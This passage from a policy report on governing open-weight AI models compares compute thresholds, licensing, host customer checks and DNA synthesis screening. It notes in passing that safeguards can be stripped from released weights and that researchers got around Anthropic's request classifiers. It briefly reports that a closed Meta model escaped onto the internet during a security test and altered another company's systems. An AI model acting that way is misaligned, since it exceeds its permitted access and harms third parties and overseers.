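These duties apply to both open and closed models, but some become much less effective once the weights are public. A developer can protect weights from theft only until it publishes them. It can report incidents it hears about, but it has no logs of what people do with their own copies. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model this would remove the official download and leave every existing copy in place. Testing and risk assessment are the most useful duties, provided the developer finishes them before publication.

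The Act does not require a licence. A developer notifies the Commission, does the work and publishes without waiting for permission. The prospect of a fine should make it careful. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Z.ai, the maximum would be €15 million, more than a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

### What American rules leave out

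The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. American export law generally does not cover information that is available to anyone. As in the Chinese draft, a developer could have avoided the licence by publishing the weights. The newsletter AI Central recounts that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The part on weights was formally repealed with the chip rule of November 2026.

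Officials have since shown they can act quickly on closed models. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, and it had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). Such controls would have come too late for a model whose weights had already been published.

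The administration also set up a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026. It has published little about the review, which apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms. They were campaigning against restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy thinks the exclusion gave them more than they needed.

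Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The exclusion would exempt version 1.2 from the federal review but not version 1.1, even though Meta could not correct version 1.2 after releasing it.

A review of an open model can measure what the model is able to do without its safeguards. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test remains informative after release, whatever users do to the safeguards. It therefore answers the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards, sometimes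 within minutes. MacCarthy instead answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by distilling their answers into another model. That answer is rather weak, because fine-tuning a closed model usually takes place on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut off the customer.

State law fills a little of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California can fine a large developer that breaks these rules, but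 nobody needs the state's permission to publish a model. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

### Three models and three thresholds

To see which models these figures catch, it helps to work out how much computation training takes. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens (words, parts of words or, in biology, units of DNA) it trains on. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, used all of its 405 billion parameters on each of about 15.6 trillion tokens:

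6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama, but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's figure. Evo 2, the open biological model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA.

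| Model | Training operations | More than 10²⁵ (EU)? | At least 10²⁶ (China, California, 2025 US rule)? | At least 2 trillion parameters (China)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |

Only Llama crosses any of the thresholds, and it crosses only the European one. Meta released it before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the European threshold, although it did better than Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Evo 2 is probably not a general-purpose model under the Act, so the Act's rules for such models would not apply to it even if it were larger. It also falls below every threshold, although biological tools are among the models that worry security experts most.

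The two Chinese thresholds also cover different models. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It would meet the Chinese size test, but would need about eleven times as much training text to meet the computation test. Its training computation would also fall just below the European threshold. Having both tests is sensible because a developer can stay under a limit on parameters by building a smaller model and training it for longer.

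### Numbers go out of date

Like lists of chemicals, computation thresholds are easy to apply but go out of date. Drug makers switched to unlisted substances on purpose, but AI models will fall below a fixed threshold even if no developer is trying to avoid the law, because training keeps getting more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained with less than the European threshold within four years.

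Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models, as it would under the chip rule. China's top-ten test avoids this problem because it always covers about the same number of models, however far the field advances. However, when an eleventh model overtakes the tenth, the tenth drops out of the ranking even though it is as dangerous as before. Its marginal risk may well have fallen if better models are freely available, but if the top ten are mostly closed, it could still be the most capable model that anybody can download.

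The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Developers of models above the threshold can argue that their model is safe enough to be exempt. The EU therefore combines a numerical threshold with judgement, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines its schedules with the general purpose criterion. But judgements take time, and designating a model after its weights are public cannot prevent their spread. To act in time, the Commission would need to know about smaller models before release, and their developers have no duty to notify it.

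### Release in proportion to evidence

The Centre for Future Generations would base the decision on tests instead of size. Under its tiered approach, developers could publish weights only to the extent that they can show it is safe. They could freely release a model with no worrying abilities. If testers found a credible threat, the developer would withhold the weights or restrict access until it could show that it had dealt with the danger.

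The Centre wants AI safety institutes to write the standards. Its first priority is to find out what open-weight models can do in specific scenarios of misuse. A developer could then present a safety case, which uses evidence and argument to support a claim, for example that a model gives a novice no significant help with a weapon. Formal international standards would take too long, so the Centre proposes that the institutes start with their own thresholds and test methods.

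The Centre's best argument is a comparison made in 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined measures of general ability. General ability is not the same as skill with weapons, and the Centre acknowledges that the measures differ from Anthropic's undisclosed tests. But if R1 could help with weapons to a similar degree, Anthropic's caution did little to keep that ability from the public. Voluntary release policies therefore have the same weakness as voluntary DNA screening, because the least careful supplier determines what everyone can get.

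Canada's risk groups for pathogens are the closest existing legal equivalent to such tiers. A microbiologist can place most pathogens in a group by looking at how they spread and whether a treatment exists, and can draw on decades of medical records. Model testers have only a few years of experience, and they have to predict what thousands of other people will later get the model to do. A model may also gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools. Even an honestly run system would sometimes put a model in the wrong tier, and if it wrongly allowed the weights to be published, the release could not be undone. This is a reason to release the most capable models in stages, starting with access through the developer's servers.

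Testing capacity need not be the main obstacle. Yuyuan Tantian, in defending Chinese policy, points out that training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, while a laboratory or government department can examine its risks with a small fraction of those resources. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers support this, but they took place after the model's release. To test a model before release, officials need the developer's cooperation or a law that requires it.

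### How many licences, and for whom?

Requiring a licence to publish models would be manageable if it covered only the original developers of leading models. Hedlin cites a count of only 96 significant models in 2025, many of them closed. Under the Select Agent Program, American officials approved ten times as many changes to the registrations of pathogen laboratories in 2024, though each decision about a model would be harder than approving one of those changes.

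The speed of reviews would matter more than the number of releases. A six-month review would roughly double open-weight models' lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. That would give defenders more time, but it would also hold back every lawful user and could leave a cautious country's developers behind their rivals. A review of a few weeks, like the two weeks Z.ai took over GLM-5.3, has much smaller drawbacks. It may be too short to fix a badly protected model, but it is long enough to find out that the model should not be released yet. Somebody would then need the power to delay the release.

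Leading developers would find it hard to stay off a register. They occupy large data centres, buy chips from a few sellers and want publicity for their models, whereas the operator of the Reedley laboratory had reason to hide. A register of the few hundred organisations able to train such models could therefore be nearly complete within a country that enforced it. University groups that build biological tools would be harder to register, because they are more numerous and may not know that a rule applies to them. Officials could begin with the kinds of tools that specialists already rate as high concern, and describe them by what they can do, as Canadian law describes pathogens.

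The comparison with laboratories fails for people who modify released models. If American officials licensed models at the rate they approve changes to laboratory registrations, they would need about two centuries to license the more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. European guidance exempts most modifiers by treating them as developers only if they use more than about a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing safeguards takes far less, and officials may never learn of someone who does it on a private computer.

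The pathogen rules require even unregistered laboratories to report any select agent they identify. A similar rule for unregistered models could require security companies and AI evaluators to report when they find that a published model has a dangerous ability its developer did not disclose. Reporting could not undo the release, but it would warn those who have to defend against the model and show officials whose next release to examine first.

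## Can companies that host models check users as DNA sellers do?

A developer that has published a model no longer controls who gets it, but most people who use a large open-weight model still depend on another company. They download the file from a site such as Hugging Face, or run the model on rented computers because their own are too small. These hosts are in roughly the same position as DNA sellers, and a government could impose similar requirements on them to refuse some customers, check the others and keep records.

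### What a host can see

A DNA order shows the seller what the customer wants as well as who the customer is. Hosts usually have less to go on.

Everyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same weights, whether they plan to translate letters or attack a hospital's network, so a download site cannot pick out suspicious downloads by their content. It can still refuse to store a dangerous model, and it can ask users who they are.

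Other hosts run open-weight models themselves and sell the answers. They are the closest match to DNA sellers, because they can see what each request asks for and which account sent it. They can also put filters around the model. These filters run on the host's computers, so a customer cannot remove them, even if someone has stripped the safeguards from the weights.

Anthropic already screens requests to its closed models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful, as described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After researchers at Amazon found a way around them, the company trained a new classifier that stops that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding requests more often. A host of open-weight models could use similar filters. But filters cost money and irritate customers, and a competitor without them can offer the same model for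 less, which is the same problem that careful DNA sellers face.

Companies that rent out computers see the least of what their users do. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes an official definition of such services, under which customers can run software "that is not predefined". The host knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It cannot tell whether they are running a language model or a weather simulation unless it inspects their private work, and many businesses would not rent a computer on those terms. A DNA seller does not have this problem because it must read the sequence to make the molecule.

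| Host | Refuse | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Remove a model | Identity and stated purpose, before the download | Who took which file |
| Company that runs the model | Drop a model or block a request | Identity, stated purpose and every request | Requests and answers |
| Company that rents out computers | Turn a customer away | Identity and stated purpose | Who rented how much, and when |

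Identity checks would also be harder for a download site to pay for than for a DNA seller. If each check cost as much as one on a DNA customer, covering the 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b would cost about $3.5 million a month with AI assistance, or about $42 million with human reviewers. The actual cost would be lower because many people download a model repeatedly, but free downloads bring in no money to cover it. Just Security objects that requiring developers to know their customers would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

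### Enforcing a ban through hosts

Refusing to host a model is simpler than checking its users. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety review. Critics usually object that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that people have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

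MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which has improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns. But someone has to make and deliver every gun, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. MacCarthy also cites child sexual abuse material, which is a closer comparison because it too consists of files. Bans on it let platforms remove known images and police prosecute people who keep them, yet the material still circulates. A ban on a model would probably also deter many people and support prosecutions, but not stop someone determined to get the file.

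In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it relies on). Whether a ban is practical depends on the host. Officials could easily order a download site to remove a model, but users could download copies elsewhere. Unlike a DNA buyer who tries one seller after another, they would run little risk of arrest, because a foreign site has no reason to report a download.

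A ban would be harder to avoid on rented computers, at least for the largest models, but also harder to enforce. Even if a user compresses each of Kimi K3's more than 2 trillion parameters to half a byte, the weights take up more than 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 H100 chips to hold them. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it for as long as they used the model. Repeat business of this kind gave drug officials leverage over methamphetamine makers. But 13 chips is a small order for a cloud company, and far below the roughly 760 at which the November rule on remote access begins to apply, so the host would have little reason to examine it closely.

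Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints. If so, cloud companies could be a chokepoint for the largest models. Download sites are a weaker candidate because someone only has to download the file once.

Existing export law gives officials little control over published weights or cloud computing. Its exemption for published material probably covers weights on a public website, and officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The November rule avoids this limit by controlling the chips instead. In June 2026 Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let officials regulate remote access directly, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*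 (2026).

American law also does not apply abroad, and MacCarthy concedes that the real enforcement problem is computing facilities and customers there. A foreign government that considered an open-weight model essential to its independence would not want to help enforce an American ban.

### When Anthropic had to exclude foreigners

In June 2026 the US government inadvertently tested how well a host can sort its users. Anthropic had released two closed models on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

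On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately and required Anthropic to deny access to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

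The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, after almost three weeks. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

The episode showed that a company running a model can cut off all its users within hours, but cannot sort them by a trait it has never checked. Mythos 5 came back first for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials could approve them by name, much as a DNA seller approves a university. According to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of screened institutions at the government's request, and opened it to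 everyone about 13 days later. Such vetting is practical for dozens or hundreds of organisations, but much harder for a service with hundreds of millions of users who expect an answer in seconds.

Large-scale identity checks may still be possible despite Anthropic's difficulty. The company had no time to collect documents, and nationality is harder to establish than a name or a payment card. With a few months' notice, it could have asked users for proof, though many might have left for a service that didn't ask. Nationality is also a poor guide to misuse, since citizens can plan attacks too. DNA sellers check whether a customer has a legitimate use for the order, which is a better guide.

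The shutdown probably did not make anyone safer. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found they could identify the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, whose leading models are open-weight. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere throughout the suspension.

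Customers could also go elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as available without borders. They see this as a response to American policy, but training a model takes longer than a day, so the directive can have influenced only the timing and the advertising.

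Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies running many models. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic. Most of this growth must have come before June, so it is little evidence about the directive. But many people evidently use open-weight models through companies that could check their requests, even though they could download the weights instead.

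The directive's legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown notes that officials had concluded in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

### The cloud rule that never took effect

Two years earlier, in January 2024, the US Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out computing power, and their foreign resellers, to verify foreign customers' identities in advance. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared this to "know your customer" duties in other industries. The rule would also have let the department restrict access for customers who used American computers for cyberattacks.

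Each company would have needed a written identification programme suited to its own risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The industry objected to much of this. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal did not explain clearly enough what a suitable programme would contain, and that it ignored what providers can find out about customers. The second complaint is more serious because a cloud company may sell through a reseller that deals with the customer, and a customer may run a service for thousands of people with whom the cloud company has no contact. The coalition wanted the department to promote the industry's own anti-abuse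 programmes before imposing any rule.

The rule never got beyond the proposal stage. Its requirement to report on training came from the 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. But the proposal also carried out an order from January 2021, as Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains, so the revocation removed only part of its basis.

Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have done little about open-weight models. The training reports would not have covered someone who only ran a published model. The identity checks were not meant for Americans, though companies would still have had to ask all customers where they came from to find the foreign ones. The rule would mainly have helped investigators trace attacks. If they linked an attack to a rented computer, they could have asked the host for the customer's verified name.

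A more useful version would apply to customers of any nationality, but only when they rent enough chips to run the largest models. Hosts could ask new customers for identification and a plausible purpose, and keep the answers with the rental records, without needing to read anyone's work. The rule would cover many ordinary businesses, and a false but plausible story would often succeed because the host, unlike a DNA seller, would have no sequence to check it against.

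### Making hosts liable

The government could instead make hosts pay when something goes wrong and let them decide how careful to be. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped the order, along with a plan to put several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would have effectively cut off unlicensed American access to their models.

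Both ideas came up again in July 2026, after some of the opponents had left government and Moonshot had released Kimi K3. The administration has sent mixed signals since then. Its voluntary review framework explicitly excludes released open models, but its approach to Chinese models is "far from resolved", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered sanctions possible. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft (itself a large host) and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

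The plan, as reported, addresses a different danger than DNA screening does. A security guarantee would protect the host's customers, for example if a hidden flaw in a model exposed their data, but it would not make the host responsible when a customer uses a secure model to attack someone else. The plan would also cover models because they are Chinese, so an equally capable American model would be exempt.

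Lawmakers could make hosts liable for misuse, but hosts would need to know what counts as reasonable care. No host can guarantee that its customers will never cause harm, and a host facing unlimited claims would probably stop offering the model. A fairer rule would protect hosts that followed an official standard for checking customers and filtering requests. DNA sellers have waited years for a comparable standard.

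Strict rules for hosts could also push customers to run open-weight models on private computers, where nobody can check them. Companies already do this to keep their data in-house and save money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. If more did so, hosts would see fewer requests, and officials would lose the monitoring that hosts had made possible.

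### Models that run at home

Small models need no host after the download, so no cloud company can refuse, check or record someone who runs one on their own computer. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about running a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes, less than a seventieth of what Kimi K3 needs.

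With the same compression, the biological model Evo 2 would take up about 20 gigabytes, so a research group could run it on a single H100 chip. Checks at cloud companies would therefore miss biological tools of this size, and only the company that runs the download site could ask who wanted them.

The boundary will also move. Suppose the number of parameters needed for a given ability halved every year. In a little over six years, an ability that now takes 2 trillion parameters would take 27 billion, few enough to run on today's laptops. If the number halved every six months, this would take about three years. Better laptops would shorten both periods.

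## Can controls on physical materials make up for uncontrolled models?

A person can run a model on a laptop without a hosting company, but the model produces only text, code and designs. Making a biological or chemical weapon also takes physical materials, so many biosecurity specialists want governments to supervise the companies that supply those materials.

### From information to material

The argument has four steps:

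1. Nobody can recall knowledge once it is public, whether it is in a scientific paper or in a model's weights.
2. Biological and chemical attacks still require materials.
3. Some of these materials come from few enough suppliers for a government to supervise.
4. Governments should therefore concentrate their controls there.

Few people dispute that AI controls based on nuclear safeguards are no longer enough. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* draws this conclusion from the spread of models that run on local hardware.

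Pathogen genomes are the main precedent for controlling materials when the information is already public. The smallpox genome is freely available online, and in 2017 scientists used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a close relative, as Stewart recounts. Guarding the remaining smallpox samples is therefore no longer enough, and control has moved to orders for DNA. According to IFP, the DNA for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. Members of Congress applied the same reasoning to AI in a letter published by the Office of Representative Julia Brownley (2024), which called DNA synthesis a "critical checkpoint" between a digital model and a biological hazard.

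An attacker who has a genome still needs laboratory skills. For decades would-be attackers lacked these skills as well as material, and if AI models supply some of the skills, controls on material have to prevent more of the attacks. In a trial that Sentinel Bio co-funded, 153 biology novices did laboratory experiments for eight weeks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the novices who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. IFP's analysts expect later trials to find a larger effect.

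### Why synthetic DNA ranked first

The third step depends on finding a material with few suppliers. Sentinel Bio's staff and their research partners spent several months comparing synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone could intervene, from pipettes to the ventilated cabinets that protect laboratory workers. They found none as promising, and IFP gives three reasons:

- Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. Many other supplies matter for only a few pathogens, so an attacker could choose a different one.
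- An order for DNA reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes does.
- Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so relatively few companies sell it, whereas laboratories can replace many ordinary supplies with homemade versions.

These reasons are persuasive for engineered pathogens. But IFP itself calls live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint, and the Reedley laboratory showed how little American law does to control most of them. Gigi Gronvall points out in 王's report that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Sentinel Bio has since started a programme on live pathogens, automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for others, according to Monrad and colleagues.

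The ranking is also the judgement of people with a stake in the result, since Sentinel Bio funds work on DNA screening. IFP explains why DNA came first but gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the alternatives were.

Even the supply of gene-length DNA is less concentrated than that of advanced chips. China has 33% of the sellers, the United States 25% and the EU 11%. If all three required screening and every seller complied, coverage would reach 69%, short of IFP's 80% target. To meet the target, other governments would have to pass similar laws, or enough companies elsewhere would have to screen voluntarily.

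### The open letter of June 2026

An open letter published on 3 June 2026, a day before IFP's comparison appeared, drew unusually broad support for DNA screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, organised it. The more than 120 signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Meta's chief AI officer, executives of DNA companies such as Twist Bioscience, and former national security officials.

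The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) makes three main requests. Sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines should have to check sequences and customers. Sellers should also record orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the checks. Finally, Congress should pass a law during its current session, while states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

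The signatories described the evidence on present danger as "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening DNA orders did not depend on any particular view of AI. This helps to explain why people who disagree about restricting AI models could agree on screening. The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, who opposes heavy restrictions on models, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models.

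The White House's November policy met part of the request, but only for federally funded buyers.

The heads of AI companies had another reason to sign. The letter contains no requirements for their own businesses, and DNA companies would have to run the checks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, describes the danger as one "that their own technology has helped create". If Congress came to see DNA as the main place for controls, AI companies might face less pressure to restrict their models.

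Some signatories want AI companies to do more. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that screening may sometimes fail and that AI companies would then have to "step up", according to WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026). Wormuth, the head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants screening to be one of several layers of defence, alongside measures such as limits on who can use risky tools.

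Self-interest does not make the proposal wrong, and DNA companies had been asking for a common rule for years. But that self-interest is a reason to reject screening as a substitute for safeguards on closed models, which companies can still monitor. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was relying on AI companies to do this voluntarily, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). When someone uses an open-weight model at home, a DNA seller may be the first outsider with a chance to notice a problem.

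### Chemicals and cyberattacks

The third step of the argument is much weaker for chemicals, because farms, factories and households buy many of the materials that attackers could use. A government that relied on material controls to offset open-weight models would therefore get less protection against chemical attacks than against engineered pathogens. It would also have to keep the controls in force, and the United States has let its programme for chemical sites lapse.

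Controls on materials don't work against cyberattacks, because an attacker needs a computer and an internet connection but no material that a supplier could refuse to sell. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

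Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both computer scientists at Princeton, therefore recommend different measures for the two dangers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they favour better DNA screening and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. They would pay experts to find flaws and help schools, hospitals and power grids test their systems to guard against cyberattacks. They call restrictions on AI models brittle because these rely on a single chokepoint. Relying on DNA screening alone would create the same problem, which is a good reason to combine it with other defences.

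### Preparing before open models catch up

Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability some months before open-weight ones do. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for cyber defenders who have access to the best closed models.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for using it. The framework divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages, while adaptation assumes the ability will spread and acts on the other three. The cyber examples in the table come from this paper, and the biological ones follow suggestions by Toner and IFP.

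| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Against cyberattacks | Against biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous uses of AI | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Initial harm from such uses | AI tools that find and fix software flaws | Stockpiles of protective equipment |
| Remedy | Damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals | Rapid production of treatments |

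Material controls are thus a form of adaptation that acts before anyone comes to harm. Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper and more organisations can develop it. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, for example, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes controlling the most advanced models of the day, which stay expensive, from controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, which gets cheaper every year. To show why the second is hard, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner would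 still delay open releases for a limited time and try to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, since both give defenders longer to prepare.

A delay prevents exposure only if defenders finish in time. If an open-weight model catches up after 6 months and the defence takes 24 months to put in place, people are exposed for 18 months. Lengthening the lag by half, to 9 months, reduces the exposure to 15 months, while halving the time needed for the defence reduces it to 6. Governments that restrict models to gain time should put at least as much effort into making the defences faster.

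The real lag may also differ between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the gap between release dates does not measure how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute or how long defenders need to turn model access into working protection. Nobody has measured either. A well-resourced group might get similar help from several weaker models, in which case withholding the best one would mostly delay novices.

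Publishing the weights can help defenders, who can then adapt a model to their own systems without depending on a company. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the net effect depends on whether these defences spread faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers. On this view, the same model could be safe to release in a well-prepared country and too dangerous in another. But a developer cannot publish weights for one country alone, so a release would have to be safe enough for the least prepared country.

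### What the time has bought so far

The clearest test came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse. CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with …* reports that the model found thousands of software flaws. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the software's maintainers had fixed only 75 by 22 May. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

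At that pace, maintainers would have fixed roughly 200 flaws by August, when GLM-5.3 appeared with some of the same abilities. They may have become faster since May, but users also have to install each fix before it protects them. Early access to a better model made flaws easier to find but didn't add people to repair them. Funding maintainers would probably have been a better use of those months than finding more flaws.

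The head start may also have been shorter than the release dates suggest. Aspen Digital describes how the security researcher Niels Provos used older models already on sale to reproduce some of the restricted models' findings.

In biology, some defences have kept up with AI. When researchers found that AI design tools had weakened some DNA checks, developers updated the screening software, according to IFP. Monrad and colleagues think many screening systems need further updates because of newer AI agents.

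Government has been slower. The new DNA screening policy will take full effect 29 months after President Trump ordered it. After OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to helping novices make known pathogens, Toner judged that the buffer for models with that ability had already begun. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months in biology, as they do in cyber skills, the policy will have taken at least four times as long as the lag.

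Medical defences take longer still. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. IFP therefore presents DNA screening as a way to gain time for what it considers the lasting solution: vaccines, treatments and protective equipment. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines prevention with early detection, tracing of attackers and preparations for an outbreak.

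Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record on such preparations "underwhelming". They blame a political system in which a president can quickly restrict a few companies, but preparing society takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospital readiness. Unlike restrictions on AI models, these would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

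## Can controls work when producers are in rival countries?

A government can stockpile vaccines and protective equipment at home without anyone's consent. It has much less power over a foreign company that sells DNA or publishes AI models, especially if the company's own government is a rival.

China has about a third of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, and the United States a quarter. If every seller outside China screened its orders and none in China did, coverage would be 67%, short of the 80% that IFP recommends. To reach 80%, about two in five Chinese sellers would also have to screen. If only American and EU sellers screened, coverage would be 36%, a level at which IFP's model shows little benefit.

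Production of open-weight AI is more one-sided, since most of the leading models are Chinese. The United States can restrict the chips that Chinese developers buy, but it cannot order those developers to keep their weights private.

### Lists, money and standards

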